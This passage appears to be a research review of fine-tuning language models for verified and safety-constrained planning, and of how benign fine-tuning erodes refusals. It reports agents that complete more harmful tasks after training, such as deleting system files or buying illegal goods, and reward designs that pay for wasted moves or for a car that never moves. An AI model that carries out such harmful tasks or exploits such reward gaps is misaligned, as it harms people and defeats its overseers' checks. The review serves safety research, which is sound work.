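Writing out the states never improved planning in these experiments, and it made no significant difference to the results of the action-validity probes. In Logistics, the random-walk model tracked the state correctly but still chose the wrong actions. Its plans were executable 97% of the time and only 3% contained a wrong state, but just 5% reached the goal.

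Part of the problem was too little training data. The states make each example much longer. Training on additional random-walk plans later raised the average share of goals reached to 97%. Emami and colleagues did not test these models on larger problems because the long outputs would have made it hard to tell a planning failure from a failure to handle long text.

These results do not contradict PDDL-Instruct, which also trained the model on VAL's feedback. They fit Huang and colleagues' finding that written-out reasoning helped more with executability than with validity. Written states may be more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) first fine-tunes agents to describe the current state and predict the next one, and reports that this improves their predictions and their answers.

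### Does the model use the information?

A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it to choose actions. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they found no causal link. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models on tic-tac-toe with GRPO, then showed them boards that could never arise in a real game. Probes separated these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models kept playing as if the boards were legal. Their training had given them no incentive to do anything else, so the example shows unused information rather than a failure to follow instructions.

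To test whether a model uses what its hidden states represent, a researcher has to change those states and see whether the model's actions change too. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, using Blocksworld with misleading names. As the model reasoned, its hidden states for a renamed action such as "attack" became more similar to those for the same action under other names. The researchers inserted these later hidden states, taken from successful attempts, early in new attempts. In the best case, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%.

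The average gain was smaller, and random changes to the early layers also helped, perhaps by weakening the words' misleading meanings. From layer 20 onwards, meaningful changes worked better than random ones. When Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted the learned representations instead, accuracy fell by 2.9 points more than in a control with shuffled representations. So the model seems to use this information, but the measured effects are modest.

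The taxi model gives much clearer results. Beckmann and colleagues calculated a direction u in the hidden state for each intersection by averaging over many rides. To move the taxi from intersection X to intersection T inside the model, they changed the hidden state at one layer to

h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X.

In 200 test scenes, X and T were both one move from the destination but required different moves. After the edit, the model chose the right move for T 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used directions for random intersections. Earlier experiments with other planning models had similar results. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), changing a model's internal record of which cells connect changed its route, and adding a connection worked more reliably than removing one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement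 Learning* (2025) reports that editing the internal plan of an agent that is not a language model changed its later behaviour.

None of these intervention studies used a language model fine-tuned on verified plans. A comparable test of Emami and colleagues' models would change the internal record of which block is on which, then check whether the next action fits the new arrangement.

Accurate planning rules can be recovered from a transformer's answers on short action sequences even when the transformer cannot apply those rules reliably over longer ones. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on sequences of up to 50 actions, with a label showing whether each action was possible. They recovered the state at each point by querying the trained model about which facts held, then inferred each action's preconditions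 and effects from the changes. An ordinary planner using these recovered rules solved every Blocksworld test problem. But on sequences of up to 200 actions, the standard transformers labelled every action correctly in only 24% to 36% of cases.

Beckmann and colleagues traced a similar failure in the taxi model, which made an illegal turn on 8.5% of difficult rides. The model's map was accurate, but on long rides, when the taxi was far from its destination, the signal for its current position weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell to 2.7%. A fine-tuned planner that fails on long plans may likewise have learned the rules but represent the current state poorly. In that case, training on longer plans would probably help more than adding short examples of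 the same rules.

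## Experiments with explicit safety constraints

A model can track every object's location correctly and still produce a plan that does something its user has forbidden. Most of the experiments so far forbade nothing, so any executable plan that reached the goal was valid. Two related studies from 2026, SafeGen-LLM in February and SLoSa in October, added formal safety constraints to the problems and trained small models to produce plans that satisfy them. The models went from solving almost none of the test problems to solving between 70% and 96%. It is less clear which parts of the training were responsible, or whether large prompted models really do worse.

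### Writing a safety rule in PDDL3

In Spanner, a worker collects spanners along a path and uses them to tighten nuts. Suppose the goal is to tighten two nuts, and nut 1 has to come first because it holds the foundation. Xu and colleagues write this rule as follows:

```
(:constraints
  (sometime-before (tightened nut2) (tightened nut1)))
```

The notation puts the later event first. If nut 2 is tight in some state, nut 1 must have been tight in an earlier one.

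Suppose a plan has the worker collect two spanners, walk to the nuts, tighten nut 2 and then tighten nut 1. Every action is possible and both nuts are tight at the end, so a check of only the preconditions and the goal would accept the plan. Because the final state is the same whichever nut is tightened first, VAL can detect the wrong order only by checking the rule against the whole sequence of states. A plan that tightens neither nut satisfies the rule but doesn't reach the goal.

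The two studies use several kinds of PDDL3 rule:

| Construct | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `always` | True in every state | A faulty gripper never holds anything |
| `sometime` | True in at least one state | The robot visits an inspection point |
| `sometime-before` | One fact must be true before another | Nut 1 is tight before nut 2 |
| `at-most-once` | True during at most one stretch of the plan | The worker enters the tool shed no more than once |

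The same rule can be written in several ways. In SafeGen-LLM, Fan and colleagues express the order for tightening the nuts as an implication that must always hold: if nut 2 is tight, so is nut 1.

PDDL3 cannot express every rule directly, because its constraints describe states, not actions. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." To enforce this rule, a developer would have to add facts to the domain, such as a record of which block moved last. Success in these experiments therefore means obeying the kinds of rule that PDDL3 can express.

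### Selecting problems in which the rule matters

Adding a rule to a problem does not guarantee that a model will learn to obey it. If the planner's usual plan already tightens nut 1 first, the model can copy that plan and ignore the rule. Xu and colleagues therefore keep a problem only if it passes this procedure:

1. A symbolic planner solves the problem without the constraint, and the verifier accepts this ordinary plan.
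2. A program adds a constraint that involves the objects and actions in the problem.
3. The verifier checks the ordinary plan against the new constraint and must report a safety violation.
4. A planner solves the constrained problem, and the verifier must accept the new plan.

In symbols, let P₀ be the original problem, τ₀ its ordinary plan, P_c the constrained problem and τ_c the new plan. With V for the verifier's verdict, the conditions are

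V(P₀, τ₀) = V(P_c, τ_c) = success, and V(P_c, τ₀) = safety violation.

The training target is τ_c. The third step removes rules that make no difference, and the fourth removes rules that no plan can satisfy or for which the planner can't find a plan. Xu and colleagues point out that the selection depends on one ordinary plan. If another planner had tightened the nuts in the right order, the same problem would have failed the third step.

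Fan and colleagues also say that solutions to the original problems do not solve the constrained versions, but they do not describe how they ensured this.

### Training and results

Both studies used Blocksworld, Spanner, Ferry and Grippers. In Ferry, a boat carries cars between locations, and in Grippers, a robot with two grippers moves objects between rooms. The models first went through SFT on accepted plans and then GRPO with rewards from a verifier.

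| | SafeGen-LLM | SLoSa |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 2,000 or 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Training prompts | PDDL | PDDL and ordinary language |
| Source of plans | The planner OPTIC | Symbolic planners, plus GPT-5.4-mini for 20% of problems |
| GRPO | 1,000 steps, 8 plans per prompt | 500 steps, 4 plans per prompt |
| Test set | 50 problems per domain | 200 problems in all |

The SafeGen-LLM paper is inconsistent about the size of its training set. According to the main experiment section, each domain had 500 problems for SFT and another 500 for GRPO, but according to the appendix, the same 500 were used for both. SLoSa used 500 problems for each stage, with no overlap, and wrote each problem in two formats.

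The next table gives the share of test problems that each model solved. The SafeGen-LLM figures for Llama-8B and Qwen3-14B are averages over the four domains:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen-LLM, Mistral-7B (Blocksworld only) | 0% | 66% | 82% |
| SafeGen-LLM, Llama-8B | 0% | 72% | 85.5% |
| SafeGen-LLM, Qwen3-14B | 1% | 87% | 95.5% |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-4B | 0% | 59% | 70.5% |
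| SLoSa, Llama-8B | 0% | 62% | 74% |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-14B | 0% | 67% | 76% |

SafeGen-LLM scored higher than SLoSa, but the test problems differed and half of SLoSa's training prompts were in ordinary language, so the scores don't show that SafeGen-LLM is the better method. SFT produced most of the improvement in both studies. Part of that improvement came from learning the format, since almost every plan from SLoSa's Qwen3 models had a format error before fine-tuning.

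GRPO added between 8.5 and 16 points. In SLoSa, nearly all of the gain came from fewer impossible actions. Qwen3-4B's precondition violations fell from 36.5% to 25%, while its safety violations stayed at 0.5%, or one plan, because SFT had left almost none for GRPO to remove. SFT left more safety violations in SafeGen-LLM. Over 400 plans from Llama-8B and Qwen3-14B, GRPO reduced them from 21 to 5, or from 6% to 1.4% of the executable plans.

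Qwen3-14B in Grippers is the clearest case of a model learning a rule. Before training, 27 of its 50 plans were executable, and 23 of those broke the safety rule. After SFT, 2 of its 48 executable plans broke it. Most untrained models produced too few executable plans for such a comparison.

Even this result does not show whether the model uses the rule. A typical Grippers rule forbids using one gripper. If the training problems always ban the same gripper, a model can learn to always use the other one. A good test would present the same problem twice with opposite rules and check that the plan changes.

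The Spanner scores, which reached 100% for SafeGen-LLM's Qwen3-14B, deserve particular caution because many test problems probably had a near copy in the training set. The problems had two or three spanners and three or four locations, which allows only 116 ways to place the spanners, and little else varies in the usual version of the domain. Blocksworld was harder, and the same model scored 88% on it.

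Fan and colleagues describe their results as "cross-domain safety generalizability", meaning that one model works in several domains, all of which were in its training data. Neither study tests a trained model in a new domain or with a new kind of rule. Earlier experiments with small models found almost no transfer to new domains, and constraints are unlikely to make transfer easier.

Xu and colleagues also adapted two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. In one task the robot has to open the refrigerator before it picks up the salmon. A plan that reverses this order breaks the constraint but still puts the salmon away. They report that both SFT and GRPO raised success in both simulators, though they trained a separate model for each simulator.

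Transfer between input formats was much better. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B only on PDDL, then gave it the same 200 test problems in PDDL, JSON (a structured data format) and ordinary language. It solved 95.5% in PDDL, 92.5% in JSON and 84% in ordinary language. The number of plans with safety violations rose from one in PDDL to eight in ordinary language. The weaker results in ordinary language matter because a robot's user is more likely to describe a task in words than in PDDL. SLoSa's models, trained on both PDDL and ordinary language, did about equally well on each.

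### How much the choice of problems contributed

Xu and colleagues tested their selection rule by training three versions of Qwen3-4B on equally large sets of accepted plans, using SFT only. One set had problems without constraints. Another was a mixture, in which the constraint ruled out the ordinary plan in half the problems and made no difference in the rest. The third had only problems that passed the selection rule. Each version then wrote plans for the 200 test problems:

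| Training set | Valid plans (95% interval) | Plans that reached the goal | Unsafe plans among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 3.5% (1.7–7.0%) | 17.5% | 80% (28 of 35) |
| Mixture | 53.0% (46.1–59.8%) | 56.0% | 5.4% (6 of 112) |
| Selected problems only | 59.0% (52.1–65.6%) | 59.5% | 0.8% (1 of 119) |

Training on plans that obey constraints clearly helps. The version trained without them broke more rules and reached the goal much less often. Its training prompts never contained a constraint, so the unfamiliar text may have disrupted its planning in general.

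The evidence for the selection rule itself is much weaker. The intervals for 53% and 59% overlap widely, and the difference could easily be chance. Unsafe plans fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but this is a drop from only six plans to one. If the two versions were equally safe, a difference at least this large would arise about 6% of the time.

The test may also favour training on the selected problems. Xu and colleagues do not say whether the test problems passed the same selection rule. If they did, they resembled the third training set more than the mixture. A model trained only on such problems gets no examples of a rule that the ordinary plan already satisfies, so it could learn to avoid the ordinary plan whenever any rule is present. Detecting this, or other unnecessary detours, would require test problems whose ordinary plan is already safe.

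The mixture is a reasonable default until someone runs that test. It produced most of the improvement even though only half of its problems required a different plan.

### Rewards from the verifier

In both studies, GRPO's reward depends first on which check the plan fails:

| Verifier's report | Reward in SafeGen-LLM | Reward in SLoSa |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 1 | 1 |
| Goal failure | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.3 to −0.1 |
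| Precondition violation | −0.6 to −0.3 | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Safety violation | −0.9 to −0.6 | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Format error | −1 | −1 |

The studies disagree about whether safety violations or precondition violations are worse. Fan and colleagues treat a safety violation as worse because it breaks an explicitly stated rule, whereas an impossible action need not lead to an unsafe state. Xu and colleagues treat a precondition violation as worse because the plan cannot run to the end.

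The choice of ranking matters most when no plan in a sampled group succeeds. Suppose two of four plans contain an impossible action and the other two break a safety rule. SafeGen-LLM's rewards make the impossible plans more likely, while SLoSa's make the unsafe ones more likely. SafeGen-LLM's ranking is safer for a robot without a verifier, because an impossible action will often fail, while an unsafe one may succeed. If a verifier blocks both kinds of plan, SLoSa's ranking may be better for learning, since a plan that runs to the end may only need its actions reordered to become valid. No experiment compares the two rankings on the same model.

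A plan's position within its interval depends on its progress. In SafeGen-LLM, progress for a precondition or safety violation is

t / L,

where t is the step at which the first violation occurs and L is the length of the reference plan. For a goal failure, progress is the share of goal facts that hold at the end.

Dividing by the reference length prevents a model from raising its progress score by writing a shorter plan. If the formula divided by the length of the model's own plan, a one-step plan that failed immediately would score 1/1, the highest possible progress. With a four-step reference plan, it scores 1/4.

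The formula still rewards a model for wasting time. A plan that picks up a block, puts it down, picks it up again and then attempts something impossible fails at step 4 and so scores 4/4. SLoSa's measure closes this gap. From the state where the plan failed, a symbolic planner calculates the shortest distance to the goal, d_res, and compares it with the distance from the start, d_init:

φ = (d_init − d_res) / (d_init + d_res + ε).

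The reward is then l + (h − l)(φ + 1)/2, where l and h are the ends of the interval and ε is a small constant. Wasted moves add nothing to the reward because they do not shorten the remaining distance.

The three-block problem shows how much the two measures can differ. C is on A, and the goal is A on B. Take three failed attempts:

| Attempt | Failure | SafeGen-LLM reward | SLoSa reward |
|---|---|---|---|
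| Pick up A, stack A on B | Step 1 impossible | −0.525 | −0.80 |
| Unstack C, stack C on B, pick up A, stack A on B | Step 4 impossible | −0.30 | −0.81 |
| Unstack C, put down C | Goal failure | −0.40 | −0.17 |

The second attempt buries B, which the goal needs, and ends five steps from the goal instead of four. SafeGen-LLM's formula still gives it the highest reward of the three, above even the third attempt, which is the first half of the best plan. SLoSa's formula gives the second attempt the lowest reward.

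This happens because SafeGen-LLM's intervals for precondition and goal failures overlap between −0.4 and −0.3. Fan and colleagues state that a more severe failure always scores lower than a less severe one, but these intervals do not ensure that. The overlap may be a mistake in the published table. If the training used these intervals, impossible plans sometimes received higher rewards than executable ones.

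SLoSa's distance may not account for the safety constraint. Xu and colleagues describe it as using the same actions and goal as the original problem and do not mention the constraint. If the planner ignores it, a plan in which the worker tightens nut 2 first gets credit for being closer to the goal. The intervals limit the effect of this, since a plan that breaks a safety rule always scores below one that only misses the goal.

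The two studies also turn rewards into updates differently. Both subtract the group's average reward, but Xu and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation. This division means that four failed plans with slightly different progress can affect the model as strongly as a group with two successes and two failures. SLoSa's results therefore probably depend more on how good the progress measure is. Xu and colleagues skip any group whose rewards are all equal.

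This kind of training also works with verifiers that do not use PDDL. *Geometry-Aligned LLM Fine-Tuning for Sequential Narrow-Opening Planning* (2026) describes a model that writes waypoints for a route through narrow openings. A path planner connects the waypoints, and a geometric verifier scores the whole motion for collisions and leaving the workspace. After SFT, GRPO trains the model using these scores.

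### Curriculum, 4-bit training and missing comparisons

A model that fails all the hard problems gets little useful feedback from them, so both studies use a curriculum that starts GRPO with mostly easy problems. SafeGen-LLM rates difficulty by problem size, for example the square of the number of blocks. SLoSa uses the length of the verified plan, a more direct measure because a problem with many blocks may need only a few moves.

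| Stage of GRPO | SafeGen-LLM: easy / medium / hard | SLoSa: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% / 25% / 5% | 60% / 30% / 10% |
| Middle | 40% / 40% / 20% | 10% / 60% / 30% |
| Late | 20% / 40% / 40% | 10% / 30% / 60% |

Both studies also store the original model's weights in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, which cuts the memory for a 14-billion-parameter model's weights from about 28 GB to about 7 GB. LoRA then trains its additional weights at higher precision. Rounding the original weights loses some information, and Fan and colleagues think their results are conservative partly for this reason, but they do not test a model at full precision.

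Neither study tests the effect of most of its design choices:

| Part of the method | Comparison in the studies |
|---|---|
| Plans that obey constraints | Yes, with a very large effect |
| Only problems that pass the selection rule | Yes, but the extra benefit over a mixture is uncertain |
| GRPO after SFT | Yes, but without a control for the extra training |
| Order of the reward intervals | None |
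| Progress scores | None |
| Curriculum | None |
| Additional plans from GPT-5.4-mini | None |
| 4-bit weights | None |

The missing control for GRPO matters because SLoSa's models saw 500 new problems during that stage, and more SFT on those problems might also have raised their scores. Each model's gain during GRPO is only moderately larger than chance variation, but all three models improved by 9 to 12 points, so the improvement is very likely real. It could have come from the verifier's rewards, the new problems or both.

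### The comparison with large prompted models

Xu and colleagues gave the same 200 problems to two much larger models without fine-tuning them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31%, compared with 70.5% for the trained Qwen3-4B. Xu and colleagues conclude that a large model is no substitute for training on safety constraints, but this is too strong, because other results for large models suggest that the set-up lowered these two models' scores.

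For a test of running time in SafeGen-LLM, Fan and colleagues chose 48 Blocksworld problems and 48 Grippers problems that were too hard for their own trained models. The older GPT-5.2 solved all of them. The planner OPTIC, with a limit of 300 seconds, solved 22 Blocksworld problems and 31 Grippers problems, and Fast Downward solved 13 and 7. GPT-5.2 took about 102 seconds per problem, which suggests that it reasoned at length. The problems probably had no safety constraints, since Fast Downward does not support PDDL3 constraints.

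Other tests without constraints had similar results. GPT-5, with default settings, solved all 45 of Corrêa and colleagues' Spanner tasks. It received two solved examples from other domains, which the models in SLoSa apparently did not.

The safety constraints may explain part of the gap, because they make planning harder and may force longer plans. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, adding a one-sentence constraint roughly halved the success of four reasoning models. But GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety constraint in only one of its 200 plans in SLoSa. Its other failures, 73% of all its plans, contained an action whose ordinary preconditions were not met.

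The output format is also an unlikely cause for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made no format errors. Claude Sonnet 5 made format errors in 10% of its plans, but even if all of those plans had been valid, its score would have been only 41%.

Reasoning is the more likely explanation. Xu and colleagues state that all models answered without a written chain of thought and with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. This cannot be fully accurate for Claude Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, users cannot change the model's default sampling temperature, so they cannot request greedy decoding in the usual way. The model also thinks before answering unless the user turns this off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six levels of reasoning effort from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default. Xu and colleagues do not report which setting they used for either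 model.

If they turned reasoning off, they compared small models trained to answer immediately with large models that couldn't use their main method for solving such problems. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that reasoning can matter a lot even in small models. It tested open reasoning models that had not been fine-tuned on plans. On the first attempt, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of 500 problems that had no safety constraints. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 64% of the Logistics problems, whereas the Qwen3-4B in SLoSa, with reasoning off and before training, solved none of its problems. The domains and constraints differed, so these figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

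Other parts of the set-up can also change a score greatly. La Malfa and colleagues built a system that translates the task into PDDL and calls a planner. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three PlanBench sets and over 90% on a fourth when it worked within this system, but did much worse on its own.

SafeGen-LLM's comparison has a similar problem. Fan and colleagues claim that their models outperform frontier models, but the only prompted commercial model in their constrained tests was GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of its family. It solved 18% of the Blocksworld problems and 20% of the Ferry problems, but 94% of the Grippers problems, where the trained Llama-8B solved 82%.

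The comparisons support only the claim that, after training, a model small enough to run on a robot can solve many constrained problems in familiar domains without a long chain of reasoning. To test whether it beats a current large model, a researcher would have to run the same 200 problems at several levels of reasoning effort and report the time and cost of each.

### Feedback from temporal logic

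Before these studies, *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) used formal safety rules to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, an early open model, for driving tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. The model described each manoeuvre as a list of steps, and a program turned the list into a controller, a set of states with rules for what to do in each. Unlike a PDDL plan, a controller reacts to what happens, for example by stopping if a pedestrian appears.

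A model checker then tested each controller against 15 traffic rules in temporal logic. One of the rules is

G(¬green traffic light → ¬go straight),

or "never go straight unless the light is green". For each pair of answers to the same task, the one that satisfied more rules became the preferred answer. The researchers trained the model with DPO on about 3,000 such pairs, and the share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%. It also rose on tasks outside the training set.

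The model checker examines every possible sequence of events, so it found faults that a person could easily miss. In one controller, the car waited for a green light and then checked for traffic and pedestrians. By the time it turned, the light could be red again and another car could be coming from the left. The controller from the fine-tuned model passed the check.

A car that never moves satisfies all five of the traffic rules that Yang and colleagues print as examples. Counting satisfied rules therefore rewards excessive caution, unless some of the other ten rules require the car to make progress. SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa avoid this problem by also requiring plans to reach the goal. The count also treats every rule as equally important, so a controller that breaks only the rule about pedestrians ranks above one that breaks two minor rules.

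Some of the same researchers later used this feedback to revise the prompt instead of the model's weights. In *LAD-VF*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the controllers and measured the share of rules each one broke. A language model then read the verifier's report and suggested changes to the prompt. They repeated this process ten times, with 20 sample plans each time. The method needs no training hardware, and a developer can read the finished prompt, unlike fine-tuned weights.

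| Method | Share of rules satisfied on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Rules added to the prompt | 1.3% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 80% |
| LAD-VF | 86% |
| LAD-VF with solved examples | 95% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 97.8% |

Fine-tuning gave the best result on these tasks, but its lead over LAD-VF with solved examples is small. It is unclear how many rules were used to get these figures. The description of the experiments says 15, but the same 86% is also reported for LAD-VF with three rules. With ten rules, LAD-VF scored only 71%.

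LAD-VF did better than the fine-tuned model on other robots, reversing the order from the driving tasks. Yang and colleagues tested the prompt and the fine-tuned model from those tasks on 20 tasks for an indoor delivery robot and 20 for a robot arm, changing only the rules and the lists of possible observations and actions. On the delivery robot, LAD-VF satisfied 88% of the rules and the fine-tuned model 63%. On the arm, the scores were 85% and 75%, a difference of about two plans out of 20, since the arm had only one rule. The larger gap on the delivery robot fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuned planners lose much of their advantage outside the domains they trained on.

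## Tests of general safety after fine-tuning

A verifier checks whether a plan works and obeys the stated rules, but not whether the goal is harmful. Suppose someone asks a household robot to pour drain cleaner into a pan of soup, and the only rule is that the robot must open the cupboard before taking out the bottle. The verifier would accept a plan with the steps in the right order. Only the model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests would keep it from writing that plan. Fine-tuning can weaken this safety training even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Researchers have measured this effect in chat models and in agents that browse websites or write code, but none of the studies of verified plans described so far appears to test for it.

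### Why harmless plans could weaken refusals

Every accepted plan is an example of compliance. SFT makes the model more likely to begin its answer with an action and, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1, less likely to begin with "I can't". This is fine for the training problems but may carry over to harmful requests. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on a set of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning on harmless web tasks, the model gave high probability to words that start the task instead.

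In SafeGen-LLM, Fan and colleagues prompt the model to return only plan lines, so none of their training examples could contain a refusal. GRPO may further discourage refusals, because a verifier would presumably count them as format errors, which earn the lowest possible reward. The training problems are harmless, so this would penalise only mistaken refusals, but the model could learn to refuse less in general.

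### Results from chat models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models of the time for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the most harmful rating, before and after fine-tuning:

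| Model | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Newer models have the same weakness, but its extent depends on the fine-tuning data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained seven chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. After training on the three sets of general instructions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 54 of 63 runs. After training on maths word problems or medical exam questions, it rose that much in only 3 of 42 runs, and those three used the same model.

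Accepted plans might do little damage because they are more like the maths problems, covering a narrow task with a checkable answer. But other results make this hard to predict. Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals after training on the maths problems in Cao and colleagues' experiment, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same problems substantially weakened them. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), harmless LoRA training raised a smaller Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

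Qi and colleagues suggested that a model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with keeping it harmless. To look for signs of forgetting, Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in the original models, then applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still worked almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions that had become more compliant.

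These models evidently still detected harmful requests but refused them less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals. However, the probes show only a correlation, and they were less accurate on requests from other sources.

### Results from agents and robots

Hahm and colleagues' study is closer to planning, because their agents carry out tasks over several steps. They fine-tuned models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding. The harmful tests had 63 web tasks, such as buying illegal goods, and 2,085 coding tasks, such as deleting system files. The harmless test for the coding agents consisted of household tasks from ALFWorld. Each cell gives the rate before and after fine-tuning:

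| Agent | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
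| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

All eight agents completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but not only because they refused less. The Qwen web agent refused slightly more often but completed four times as many harmful tasks, so it must have become more capable. For the Llama coding agent, refusals fell by 13 points while harmful completions rose by 23, so the drop in refusals can explain only a little over half of the rise. Fine-tuning on accepted plans is also meant to make a model more capable, so it could increase harmful completions even if refusals stay constant.

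*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a written plan. It paired safe tasks with unsafe ones that need nearly the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. After training only on safe tasks, a model called π0 completed 46% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones on a real robot arm. The study does not show that training removed any refusals, and there may have been few to remove, since the embodied agents in *RoboSafe* (2025) refused only about 2% of unsafe instructions.

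Safety training can also survive later training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models on simulated tool-use tasks, first for safety and then for helpfulness. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained. Safety here mostly meant handling legitimate requests with care, such as not deleting important files when a user asks for more disk space. The result may not apply to ordinary SFT on plans, because Plaut used DPO, which keeps the model close to a frozen copy of the safety-trained model, and ordinary SFT has no such constraint.

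### Ways to preserve refusals

All the tests of countermeasures below used chat models, web or coding agents, or robot controllers. None used a model fine-tuned on verified plans.

The most direct remedy is to mix refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20–22%, still about four times its original rate. Chen and colleagues had much more success training on equal numbers of safe tasks and refusals. On the real arm, π0 went from completing 39.6% of unsafe tasks to 0.4%, while its success rate on safe tasks hardly changed. But the refusals came from the same kinds of scenario as the test, so the robot might not refuse tasks with unfamiliar hazards. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved safe and unsafe tasks that looked alike.

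*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that training on too many refusals makes a model reject harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained for safety refused 32–36% of ordinary harmless prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks to the training data reduced this to 14–17%, but the success rate of real attacks rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. Training data for a household planner could similarly pair a refusal to microwave a phone with a plan for microwaving soup.

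Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the weights also helps preserve safety. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions. It then complied with 34–59% of harmful requests when they used LoRA and 54–84% when they trained all the weights. Many planning studies already use LoRA.

SafeLoRA goes further by adjusting the LoRA update to keep it near the direction in which the original safety training moved the weights. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured the cost on maths problems with Llama-3.1-8B:

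| Method | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |

The most accurate version loses less than a point of accuracy, while the safest loses most of the benefit of training. Results also vary between models and tasks. On science questions, both SafeLoRA versions of Qwen3-8B were less accurate than the ordinary LoRA version and gave more harmful answers (6.6% and 9.7%, compared with 5.7%).

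A lower learning rate is another way to limit the change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), cutting the rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment that GPT-4o picked up from insecure code and preserved 97.7% of its task performance. The same paper recommends stopping training early, but this may not work as well with harmless data. In Cao and colleagues' runs, about 40% of the rise in harmful compliance had occurred by step 25 of 200. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then improved, so a developer who stops early might stop at the worst point.

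Freezing parts of a model can preserve its refusals when the fine-tuning data contains a few harmful examples. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, five of them harmful. With its safety layers frozen, the model learned the task and still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% without freezing. When 15 of the examples were harmful, the model with frozen layers refused only 8–14%. Freezing looks promising for fine-tuning on accepted plans, which rarely contain anything openly harmful.

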